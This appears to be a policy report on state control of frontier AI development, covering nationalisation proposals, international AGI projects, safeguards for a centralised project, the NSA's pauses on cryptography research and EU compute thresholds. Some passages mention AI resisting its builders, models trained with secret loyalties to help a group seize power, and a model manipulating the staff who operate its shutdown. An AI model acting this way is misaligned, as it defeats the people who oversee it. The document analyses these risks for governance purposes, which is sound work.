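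The Trump administration has compared its AI science programme with the Manhattan Project, but the programme does not put the state in charge of a frontier model. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes as a science programme uniting 15 federal agencies with universities and industry. Officials have compared its urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project's. According to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese account of the programme, it has more than $5 billion in federal commitments, and in July 2026 the Department of Energy chose its first 278 projects from over 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them and companies only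 19. The projects apply AI to subjects such as nuclear energy, new materials and quantum computing.

The government came closer to coercion in February 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a dispute over the military's use of AI. The Pentagon threatened to make Anthropic change its terms of service by using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It eventually designated the company a supply chain risk, as jhallard recounts in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's existing models and did not ask for control of the next training run.

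Others wanted the public to own part of the companies. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that Trump planned to discuss public stakes with AI companies and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted half, though no legal mechanism existed. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a 5 per cent stake in each leading company, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. A shareholder with 5 per cent gets dividends and perhaps some information, but cannot normally stop a training run.

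Calls for full nationalisation followed. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argued that market incentives had come to control two companies founded out of distrust of corporate AI. In October, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compared AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer had already replied to such proposals in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warning that officials would pick winners and losers and that markets would stagnate. His objection applies to state ownership of the AI industry in general, but it is weaker against proposals for the state to control only the few most dangerous models.

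On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes it as a four-member team under Jay Clayton that coordinates federal work on AI, although the name suggests something like Aschenbrenner's project.

Aschenbrenner's forecast has partly come true. The frightening demonstrations he predicted have arrived about when he expected them, with Mythos Preview finding zero-day flaws without help and OpenAI's models attacking Hugging Face. The US government has threatened to compel one developer and has discussed taking stakes in several. The developers have not merged and Congress has not approved the trillions of dollars he predicted, but his forecast runs until 2028.

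### The Manhattan Project as a model

The Manhattan Project supports Aschenbrenner's view that governments start late. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about a possible atomic bomb in 1939. Roosevelt formed a committee, but the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for research funding and received only $6,000. In March 1941, the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale effort began that December. Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, believed that the government's slowness delayed the project by at least a year. Once the government committed, it moved quickly, and in the peak year it spent about 0.4 per cent of GDP on the project.

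The Manhattan Project also shows how hard such a project is to stop. Many of the scientists joined because they feared a German bomb. Common Dreams argues that this threat had largely subsided by the time the project was well under way, and that wartime secrecy suppressed dissent. Germany surrendered in May 1945. In July, 70 scientists signed Szilard's petition to limit the bomb's use, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. An AGI project meant to beat China might similarly continue after China had fallen far behind, especially if few people were allowed to know the size of the lead.

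The analogy with the Manhattan Project is poor in other respects. The wartime government recruited the scientists, built the sites and planned the work itself. Today private companies already employ the leading researchers and own most of the relevant data centres, so a government would have to take over or absorb businesses with customers and shareholders. The engineers at Los Alamos also had a clear goal, because they could tell whether a bomb had exploded, whereas people may disagree about whether a system is AGI even after using it. Unlike a bomb, an AGI system might also help to design its successor or resist the people who built it.

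Gibbons thinks the analogy is useful mainly as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Nationalising the company might just move that decision from a chief executive to a president.

### One Western project or several

The most careful comparison of the options is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought. They ask what would change if a single project replaced all the Western AGI projects.

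If a government-led project had no Western rivals, it would have less reason to neglect safety for speed. Davidson and Hadshar think this benefit is real but smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can race each other and a government could slow down several companies by regulating them. Competition also leads companies to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible and try to sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

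Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 shows that competition does not rule out a pause. But a single project could pause for longer without falling behind an American rival.

**Racing with China.** A country with a long lead can slow down near the end, when doing so matters most, without falling behind. Speeding up early could therefore reduce racing later. Suppose, for illustration, that China will reach AGI in 36 months and that separate American companies will get there in 30. If pooling their chips cuts the American time to 24 months, the American lead grows from six months to 12, and the project could spend much of that time on safety.

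But China may also centralise. If it then reaches AGI in 28 months, the American lead shrinks to four months. In RAND's *Two Moonshots* exercise, news of a Chinese crash programme made some American players want to speed up, and Chinese officials might react to an American project in the same way. They could also try to obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and fewer teams could mean fewer new ideas. The project's leaders might also find it politically difficult to pause a programme that Congress had funded to win the race. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that nobody can say whether centralising would make this race better or worse.

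A single project could make model weights easier to secure, because it would have fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attacks might come earlier and with more resources. Its size could create weaknesses too, since every extra employee or building gives spies another way in. The government could also improve security without a single project, by protecting several companies or requiring them to meet high security standards at their own expense.

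These effects probably differ between thieves. Stronger defences would keep out criminals and weaker states, which might never have been able to mount a serious attack on the project. China has the skill to mount one and would have a stronger motive than before. Centralising is therefore more likely to limit the general spread of dangerous models than to stop China from stealing them. That weakens Aschenbrenner's main argument, because China is the thief he worries about most.

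Davidson and Hadshar worry most that the project would concentrate power, and they describe three ways this could happen. First, the project would hold resources that were previously spread among several developers, and nobody outside it would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. Second, without competitors, it would have little reason to sell its best systems cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker AI. Third, it would work more closely with the government than any one company does now, because a president could be more deeply involved in one project than in each of five.

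In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently. Someone might train the AI to have a secret loyalty, so that it would appear to serve the public while obeying one person. Rival developers with similar systems could detect or resist this, but in a centralised project, the only experts able to notice might work for the person responsible.

A better design would reduce the danger. The law could require the project to publish its risk assessments, bar it from political lobbying, and let many companies adapt and sell its models. Davidson and Hadshar consider such rules less reliable than competition. Rules constrain the project only if someone can enforce them, whereas a company loses customers when it stops selling good products.

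### How strong the case against centralising is

Davidson and Hadshar lean against centralising AGI development because they think it would concentrate power to an extreme degree, and that other measures could provide most of the benefits. They are very unsure of this view and offer it only as a best guess, but they say nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. They also think that how well either arrangement is run matters more than which one is chosen.

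Several of their assumptions could be wrong. Separate companies may be impossible to secure. China may lack the chips to respond, in which case pooling would lengthen the American lead after all. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and people who think it much higher have reason to accept more political risk in return for a longer pause.

Aschenbrenner would reply that private development also concentrates power, and in people who face fewer checks. The American armed forces could already overthrow the government, but courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained them. By comparison, he says, the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. This is a good argument against trusting the companies, but a weaker one for trusting the state. Generals need soldiers who will obey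 them, but Aschenbrenner himself observes that a chief executive planning a coup would no longer need staff to cooperate, because AI would be doing most of their work. The same would be true of a president whose project ran on AI workers, so the old restraints on the military might not restrain the project.

Another reply is that Davidson and Hadshar compare centralising with competent regulation, which may never exist. By late 2026 the federal government still relied mainly on voluntary arrangements, apart from its sudden intervention over Claude Fable 5. But the same officials would have to run a centralised project. Poor regulation is therefore a reason to centralise only if the government would manage development better than it regulates it. Aschenbrenner thinks it might, because a chain of command can make quick decisions that a regulator cannot.

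Some supporters say the debate is pointless because centralisation will happen anyway. Training runs may become so expensive that only one developer can afford them, or AI that improves itself may give the leader an advantage that rivals cannot overcome. Davidson and Hadshar accept that there will probably be fewer projects, but argue that two developers could share the market profitably if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. A government could limit the leader's advantage by requiring it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing power.

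They also suggest two arrangements between the extremes. A central project could do only the pre-training and safety tests, then share its models with several companies that would refine and sell them. Alternatively, companies could stay separate but have to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model, which would amount to licensing.

### Soft nationalisation and partnerships

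In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a research group, used the term "soft nationalization" for government control of AI companies without full ownership. Officials would combine whatever measures national security seemed to require, such as security standards, staff vetting, a say in company decisions or limits on who can use a model. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word "nationalisation" can obscure as much as it explains.

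*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains how the Defense Production Act might give the US government extensive control over AGI development. Under the Act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and can control the distribution of essential materials and services. If the government claimed most advanced chips for its own project, it could in effect ban frontier training everywhere else without buying any companies. Lawyers dispute whether the president could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

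Soft nationalisation can begin later than a merger and still be useful. If officials learn of a dangerous model while a company is using it internally, they can send security staff and restrict access within days, provided they already know the company and its systems. It would do less to reduce racing, because each company would still want to be first. It also lacks a clear starting point. Congress would have to debate a law creating a national AGI project, but it might never vote on a series of contracts, threats and informal requests that together gave the executive branch the same power.

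The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, examined possible government roles in a 2025 report by Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney. It also held a workshop where six professional forecasters and five policy experts considered the period around "AIR-10", an automated AI researcher able to compress ten years of progress into one. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, described the results in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). The participants saw advantages in direct government leadership, particularly for security and coordination, but doubted that the state could manage a field in which a few private companies employ most of the talent. They thought the government's clearest role was protecting those companies from foreign spies.

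Laye concluded that the exercise had ruled out a new Manhattan Project under the current administration. Eleven people's doubts are not enough to establish that. The administration also made threats and talked of public stakes in 2026, which suggests that its view of the state's role in the economy was less settled than he assumed.

Laye's alternative follows Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped private companies produce Covid-19 vaccines within a year. The government would set targets and tests, fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing and provide security. To succeed, it would have to get involved at the research stage, before companies had committed their chips to other plans. Laye was certain that such a programme could achieve AIR-10 in a year. That looks too confident, since nine months later Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not reached even the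 company's much lower threshold of two years' progress in one. A more basic weakness is that AGI has no safety trials as reliable as the established ones that vaccines had to pass, so a government that copied Warp Speed would speed up development without that protection.

### An international project on the model of Intelsat

In *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill proposes that several governments build AGI together through a project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. His treaty would allow development to continue under a shared monopoly, whereas other authors propose treaties to halt it.

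The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. They would invite other countries, including China, to join later. The organisation would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would need the organisation's approval to train their own models with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations, ten times Belfield's threshold, and inspectors would check that such models could not do much to automate AI research.

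The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. All countries in good standing, whether members or not, would share another 10 per cent, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would be in proportion to equity, except that companies would have no votes.

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the vote. These include which company to hire, what limits to set on the AI's values, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. The United States could block any of these, but to pass one it would need almost 15 more percentage points of the vote, nearly all that the other founders hold.

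This protection would fail if companies bought 22 of the 23 per cent of equity on sale and the organisation counted votes only as a share of the 78 per cent held by countries. The United States would then have exactly two-thirds of the votes and could take major decisions alone. A further rule in MacAskill's summary would prevent this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. His draft treaty leaves out this rule, but countries that joined to restrain the United States would want it restored.

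The physical safeguards also have limits. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, so that no country could use a stored copy alone, and each would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. But a data centre needs the complete weights to run a model, and half the computing power would be on American soil. A US government willing to break the treaty might be able to seize a working system before the others reacted. MacAskill mentions an alternative in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States might find this easier to accept, but it would restrain the US less.

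MacAskill argues that coalitions are less likely than single countries to become dictatorships, because each member fears the others and will insist on checks. This partly answers Davidson and Hadshar's worry about concentrated power, though outsiders would still depend on a monopoly. He supports the project only tentatively. He worries about bureaucracy, and has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal because he now gives more weight to the possibilities that an intelligence explosion will be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

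The United States would gain money, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips by joining this plan, but it has little reason to share control while its leaders see AI as just another important technology. If they came to expect an intelligence explosion, the other countries' threats to withhold chips or chipmaking machines would have more effect, but there might be only months left to negotiate. Once the United States had a system that could design its own chips and weapons, its allies would have little left to bargain with, so they would have to join before then. MacAskill therefore recommends drafting the treaty now, in case some event suddenly changes political opinion.

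### Safeguards and when to set them up

Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would make a centralised US project to develop AGI safer, without taking a position on whether the United States should pursue one. She proposes seven features, and some of the most important concern who has the authority to stop the work.

Technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe to continue, before pre-training, post-training and internal use, and each time the model received access to new systems or more computing. A civilian board of technical experts would have to approve each step by more than a simple majority. If the staff could not make the case, the project would stop there. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that pauses will probably be necessary, because it may become possible to train a very advanced system before anyone knows how to write a convincing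 safety case for one.

Even a junior employee could halt a training run immediately. Extending the halt beyond about an hour would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would have the final word. Spies or disgruntled staff could use this rule to sabotage the project, but she thinks the need for senior approval would limit the damage. The president could also order a halt, for instance during a diplomatic crisis. The employee who carried out these orders would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

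Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, warnings would have to reach the top quickly. Staff would report every quarter, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. For emergencies, she suggests copying CRITIC, the system American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. The plan also includes auditors separate from the people who manage risk, protection for whistleblowers, and research on ways to verify an international agreement.

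These features guard against accidents better than against a seizure of power. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had become powerful enough. A board that could refuse permission but had no control over the chips, the guards or the money would depend on the president's willingness to obey it. The board would be harder to ignore if Congress, the courts or, as in MacAskill's plan, other countries held some of that control.

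Most of this has to exist before the first large training run, because the first checkpoint comes before pre-training. Some of the work can begin without a decision to centralise. CAISI could work on tests for the most dangerous abilities, and Congress could clarify whether whistleblower law covers contractors on such a project. The merger would take time. OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with a rival that came close to AGI first and to assist it instead, but other companies might have to be bought or compelled, and their staff could resign.

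The board's authority is harder to arrange in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it should come from an act of Congress, which could take years, but a president might try to start a project immediately under the Defense Production Act. Unless Congress legislates first, a project started in a crisis will probably begin without a board that can stop it.

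## The NSA and cryptography research, 1975 to 2026

A government can also intervene at the research stage without taking over development. The National Security Agency has tried this twice in cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret and proving who sent them. In the 1970s it tried to restrain university researchers, and in 2026 it asked AI companies to stop looking for new ways to break codes. The agency both protects American communications and reads foreign ones. Public research helps with the first task but can make the second harder.

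### The dispute of the 1970s

In 1975, NSA officials told the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography research. The foundation's lawyers could find no law that gave the NSA this exclusive authority.

The following year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a separate private key can read it, so strangers can communicate securely without first exchanging a secret. Three researchers at MIT devised a practical version in 1977.

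That July, an engineer named Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the professional society that published much of this work. He warned that publishing cryptography papers or presenting them at international meetings could break American arms export law, which covered technical information as well as equipment. Meyer signed the letter as a private member, but reporters soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative.

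The letter had an effect anyway. MIT delayed mailing copies of its researchers' paper while lawyers considered the risk. At a conference that October, Hellman presented the work of two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, because Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily than a student.

In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that it would be unconstitutional to use the export rules to make scientists get permission before publishing their own ideas about cryptography. But researchers did not know about this advice at the time, and uncertainty about the law made universities cautious.

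The government has a more direct power under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it forbid inventors to discuss what they have described in a patent application. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and on a group in Seattle that had invented a cheap voice scrambler. Davida's university protested publicly, the press publicized both cases, and the government withdrew both orders that year.

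Admiral Bobby Inman, who had become the NSA's director in 1977, then tried persuasion. In a speech in January 1979, he argued that unrestricted publication could seriously damage the agency's ability to read foreign messages and protect American ones. Critics thought the government had too much power over private research on codes, but Inman thought it had too little. He asked academics to help find a compromise.

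### Voluntary review before publication

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, brought together a study group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial of a voluntary system in which authors would send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication. The agency would quickly ask for any changes and explain its reasons as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, only two of them chosen by the NSA, and would remain free to ignore both the agency and the committee.

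Davida dissented, arguing that restraints would harm research and leave civilian data less secure, and that the NSA had not shown that publication did enough damage to justify the restraints.

Some authors did submit papers during the 1980s. Published figures on how many the agency reviewed or changed are patchy, and even a complete count would leave out researchers who never took part. The system's main weakness showed in a well-known case from 1989, when Merkle, by then at Xerox, wrote a paper describing new ciphers and the company sent it to the NSA. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But copies had already gone to other reviewers, and John Gilmore, a programmer and civil liberties campaigner, obtained one and posted it on the internet.

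The arrangement faded as the field grew. Cryptographers founded their own conferences and an international association, banks and software companies wanted strong encryption, and researchers abroad had no reason to consult an American spy agency. By the 1990s the main dispute was over the use and export of encryption software, which the government also failed to control.

### The findings of 2026 and the request to pause

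At first, Anthropic published what its models discovered about cryptography. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two improved attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. Neither attack affected any system in use.

Other discoveries that year were more serious, and the companies took them to the government privately. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. These conversations had been going on since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that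 China might steal it.

The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that officials saw no immediate threat but researchers expected the attacks to improve.

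The next day, the New York Times reported the request to pause. Its sources said that the NSA had made the request weeks earlier and had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

OpenAI and Anthropic responded on 5 December with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping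 to develop new attacks.

They did not announce a pause, and they argued that testing models' cryptographic abilities before release gives defenders more time. They also withheld the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they told the government.

Anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, dates Anthropic's pause to October and Google's to November. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied. The companies' statement is consistent with a pause, since they could have stopped looking for new attacks while still assessing the ones they had. OpenAI's Sam Altman did not confirm a pause either, but said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees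 the results.

The NSA was by then considering more lasting controls. Reuters' sources described three proposals:

- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery made with AI.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. On 8 December the agency replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" and was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The first claim is hard to reconcile with a two-month halt at Anthropic, unless the agency meant AI in general and not cryptography.

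### Careful disclosure without slower research

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who shared the 2012 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, accepts part of what the NSA wanted. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers. She thinks responsible disclosure is essential when a discovery threatens systems in use, particularly if defenders need time to assess it and make repairs, but she objects to slowing the research itself.

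Goldwasser's first reason is that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If researchers stop trying, the cipher is no stronger, and its users have less reason to trust it. Her second is that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies, so a pause by legitimate researchers does not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but neither argument depends on it.

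Her second argument shows that a pause cannot keep a weakness secret for good, but a short delay might still help if defenders used the time to replace vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organisations with older equipment will probably take longer. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, Chinese developers could match the models that made these discoveries before most of the repairs are done, whether or not American companies pause. The gap may be larger, because the American companies used models they had not released.

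The fear of theft gives the NSA a better argument. Once a company develops a practical method of breaking encryption, spies will badly want it, and China could steal it. The agency also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. New encryption will not protect messages already copied, so a stolen method would remain useful long after every system had switched to it.

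That is a reason to protect or postpone work on complete attacks, but a much weaker reason to stop all research on weaknesses. Defenders need some of that research to decide what to replace first and to check whether the replacements are sound. The NSA reportedly offered to let a small team continue, which is consistent with this distinction, but a small team working in secret loses most of the outside scrutiny that Goldwasser values.

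### Who held the knowledge, and who could rediscover it

The NSA's most successful request of the 1970s was for IBM to keep a method of attacking ciphers secret. IBM's staff discovered the method in 1974, while designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard. It was powerful and worked against many ciphers, so they strengthened their own design against it and, after discussions with the NSA, kept it secret. Academics did not publish it until 1990. IBM controlled all the staff who knew the secret, and it could still sell the cipher without explaining how it had chosen the design.

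University researchers were much harder to restrain. They worked in many places with little more than pen and paper, and their careers depended on publishing. They could also rediscover what governments kept secret. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out the essentials of public-key cryptography by 1973 and told nobody outside government, but researchers at Stanford and MIT reinvented it within four years.

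In 2026 the knowledge was concentrated again, in a few companies with the best models and enough computing power to use them. The NSA could reach most of the leading American work by talking to three of them. These companies had reason to listen because they depended on the government's goodwill in other matters. For example, the NSA helped decide which models counted as covered under Executive Order 14409. Unlike an academic, a company can also keep a mathematical discovery secret and still profit from the model that made it.

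But rediscovery is probably easier than it was for IBM's method. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses within months, without working together, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. Any developer whose models improve at mathematics may soon be able to do the same. Rivals also learned from the public warnings that there were weaknesses to find. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Reuters, expects foreign companies to do the work that Americans cannot, because there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

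### What voluntary review could achieve

Under the 1981 system, the NSA reviewed finished papers. By then the author had made the discovery and had often discussed it with colleagues, so the agency could hope at most for a delay or the removal of a few details. In 2026 the NSA learned of the discoveries before publication and could ask the companies to stop before they had developed a complete attack. It also had time to prepare a warning, though VandeHei reports that the agency issued the warning sooner than even the companies expected.

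This early access depended on the companies' willingness to report, since no one outside them could have known what an unreleased model had discovered. They will have less reason to report the next finding if they expect the NSA to respond by freezing a whole field of research. A formal right to see findings first would make the government less dependent on that willingness, but officials would still need a way to tell whether a company had withheld anything.

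A first look also creates a conflict of interest, because an agency that breaks codes may prefer to exploit a weakness before telling anyone to repair it. In this case the NSA quickly issued a warning. The 1981 plan gave some protection against such conflicts, since authors could appeal to a committee that the agency did not control and could publish regardless of its decision. The plan and Davida's dissent were both public. The 2026 request had no published terms, end date or route of appeal. VandeHei compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", though he considers its handling of the encryption problem smart and proactive.

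Academics have less protection from the new arrangement than they had from the old one. The NSA could discourage Hellman's students from speaking but could not take away their tools, whereas an AI company can withdraw its tools from every customer at once. By 8 December, Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* had announced limits meant to stop people from using Claude to find new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography.

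Paul Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, calls the safety concerns legitimate but thinks that broad restrictions could be catastrophic for public research. Grubbs (2026) argues in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that such restrictions would hamper the engineers who need AI to understand the new weaknesses, find vulnerable systems and design replacements. He expects large companies to negotiate exceptions that start-ups and independent researchers will not get. He fears that the NSA could eventually gain the control over academic cryptography that it has sought at various times over the past fifty years.

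Anthropic expects the limits to affect fewer than 0.006 per cent of sessions with its Opus models. Cryptographers make up a tiny share of users, so that figure gives little indication of how much the limits will hinder them. The company concedes that the safeguards may block some permitted work, including the design of new cryptography and research in number theory. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further on the same day and suggested that some dangerous abilities, including breaking encryption, might be reserved for government institutions and national laboratories. Under such a rule, academics outside those institutions would have to test the new encryption with weaker tools than the people trying to break it.

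## Duties set by law before release in the European Union and China

The companies chose to report the cryptographic weaknesses to the NSA, but in the European Union and China, the law sets when a developer must first contact the state. In the EU, the timing depends on the amount of computing used in training, so contact can come before the model exists. China ties contact to the launch of a public service. The model is finished by then, but officials can still stop the service from opening.

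### The EU's computing threshold

In the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning that they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. A model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations (single calculations such as a multiplication). The total includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, as well as the main training run.

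Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. Developers usually learn this before the model reaches the threshold, because they plan large training runs long in advance. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they should therefore estimate the total training compute before the main run starts.

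The developer must notify the Commission but does not need its permission to train the model. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject that argument. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, for instance because of the model's autonomy or the tools it can use. A developer that objects to such a designation must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

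Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers that hold it. The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It did not change the notification procedure.

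### A worked calculation

Consider a model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. The total is therefore:

6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations

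The model crosses the EU's line about 28 per cent of the way through training, after some 4.2 trillion tokens. If the developer has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, training takes about 104 days and the model crosses the line on day 29. The developer chose the size of the model and the amount of data before it reserved the chips, so it already knew that the model would cross. If it settled those plans at least two weeks before the start, the Commission should hear before training begins. If the two weeks began only when the model crossed the line, the Commission might hear nothing until day 43.

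The amount of computing used to train a model is a usable early signal of its capability, because more computing has generally produced more capable models. Developers have to budget for the computing before training starts, and regulators can compare a developer's estimate with records of chips and electricity.

Training compute is a poor measure of danger. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the model in the example used 40 billion of its 400 billion, training would take 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, well below the threshold, although the model might be nearly as capable. Training methods also improve every year, so reaching the same ability takes less computing. The total also leaves out the computing a finished model uses to work through a problem. A specialised biology model could be dangerous after a much smaller training run, and a large general model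 with good safeguards might do little harm.

The threshold also captures more models as computing gets cheaper. The example closely resembles Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024 after about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and which is now far behind the frontier. Belfield's proposed threshold is ten times higher. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but raising it would exclude more of the efficient models that a computing threshold already handles badly. The threshold works best for deciding which developers must talk to the regulator, which can then use tests of the model to decide what happens next.

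### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned the Act's general duties into specific steps. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

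A signatory must adopt a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. The framework sets levels of risk and the safeguards each level requires. In it, the company also estimates when its models will reach a higher level, and explains whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to continue development.

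Some duties apply while the model is still inside the company. The developer must run quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a given amount of training or when more staff get access. Worrying results should lead to a fuller assessment, and the company may continue development only if it judges the risks acceptable. Its security measures must cover unreleased weights and theft by insiders, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes.

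Before release, the developer carries out a full risk assessment, normally with help from independent evaluators. It must then send the AI Office a Model Report describing the model, its risks and the safeguards. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although in some circumstances the developer can send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 working days later. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so a company could submit it and release the model on the same day.

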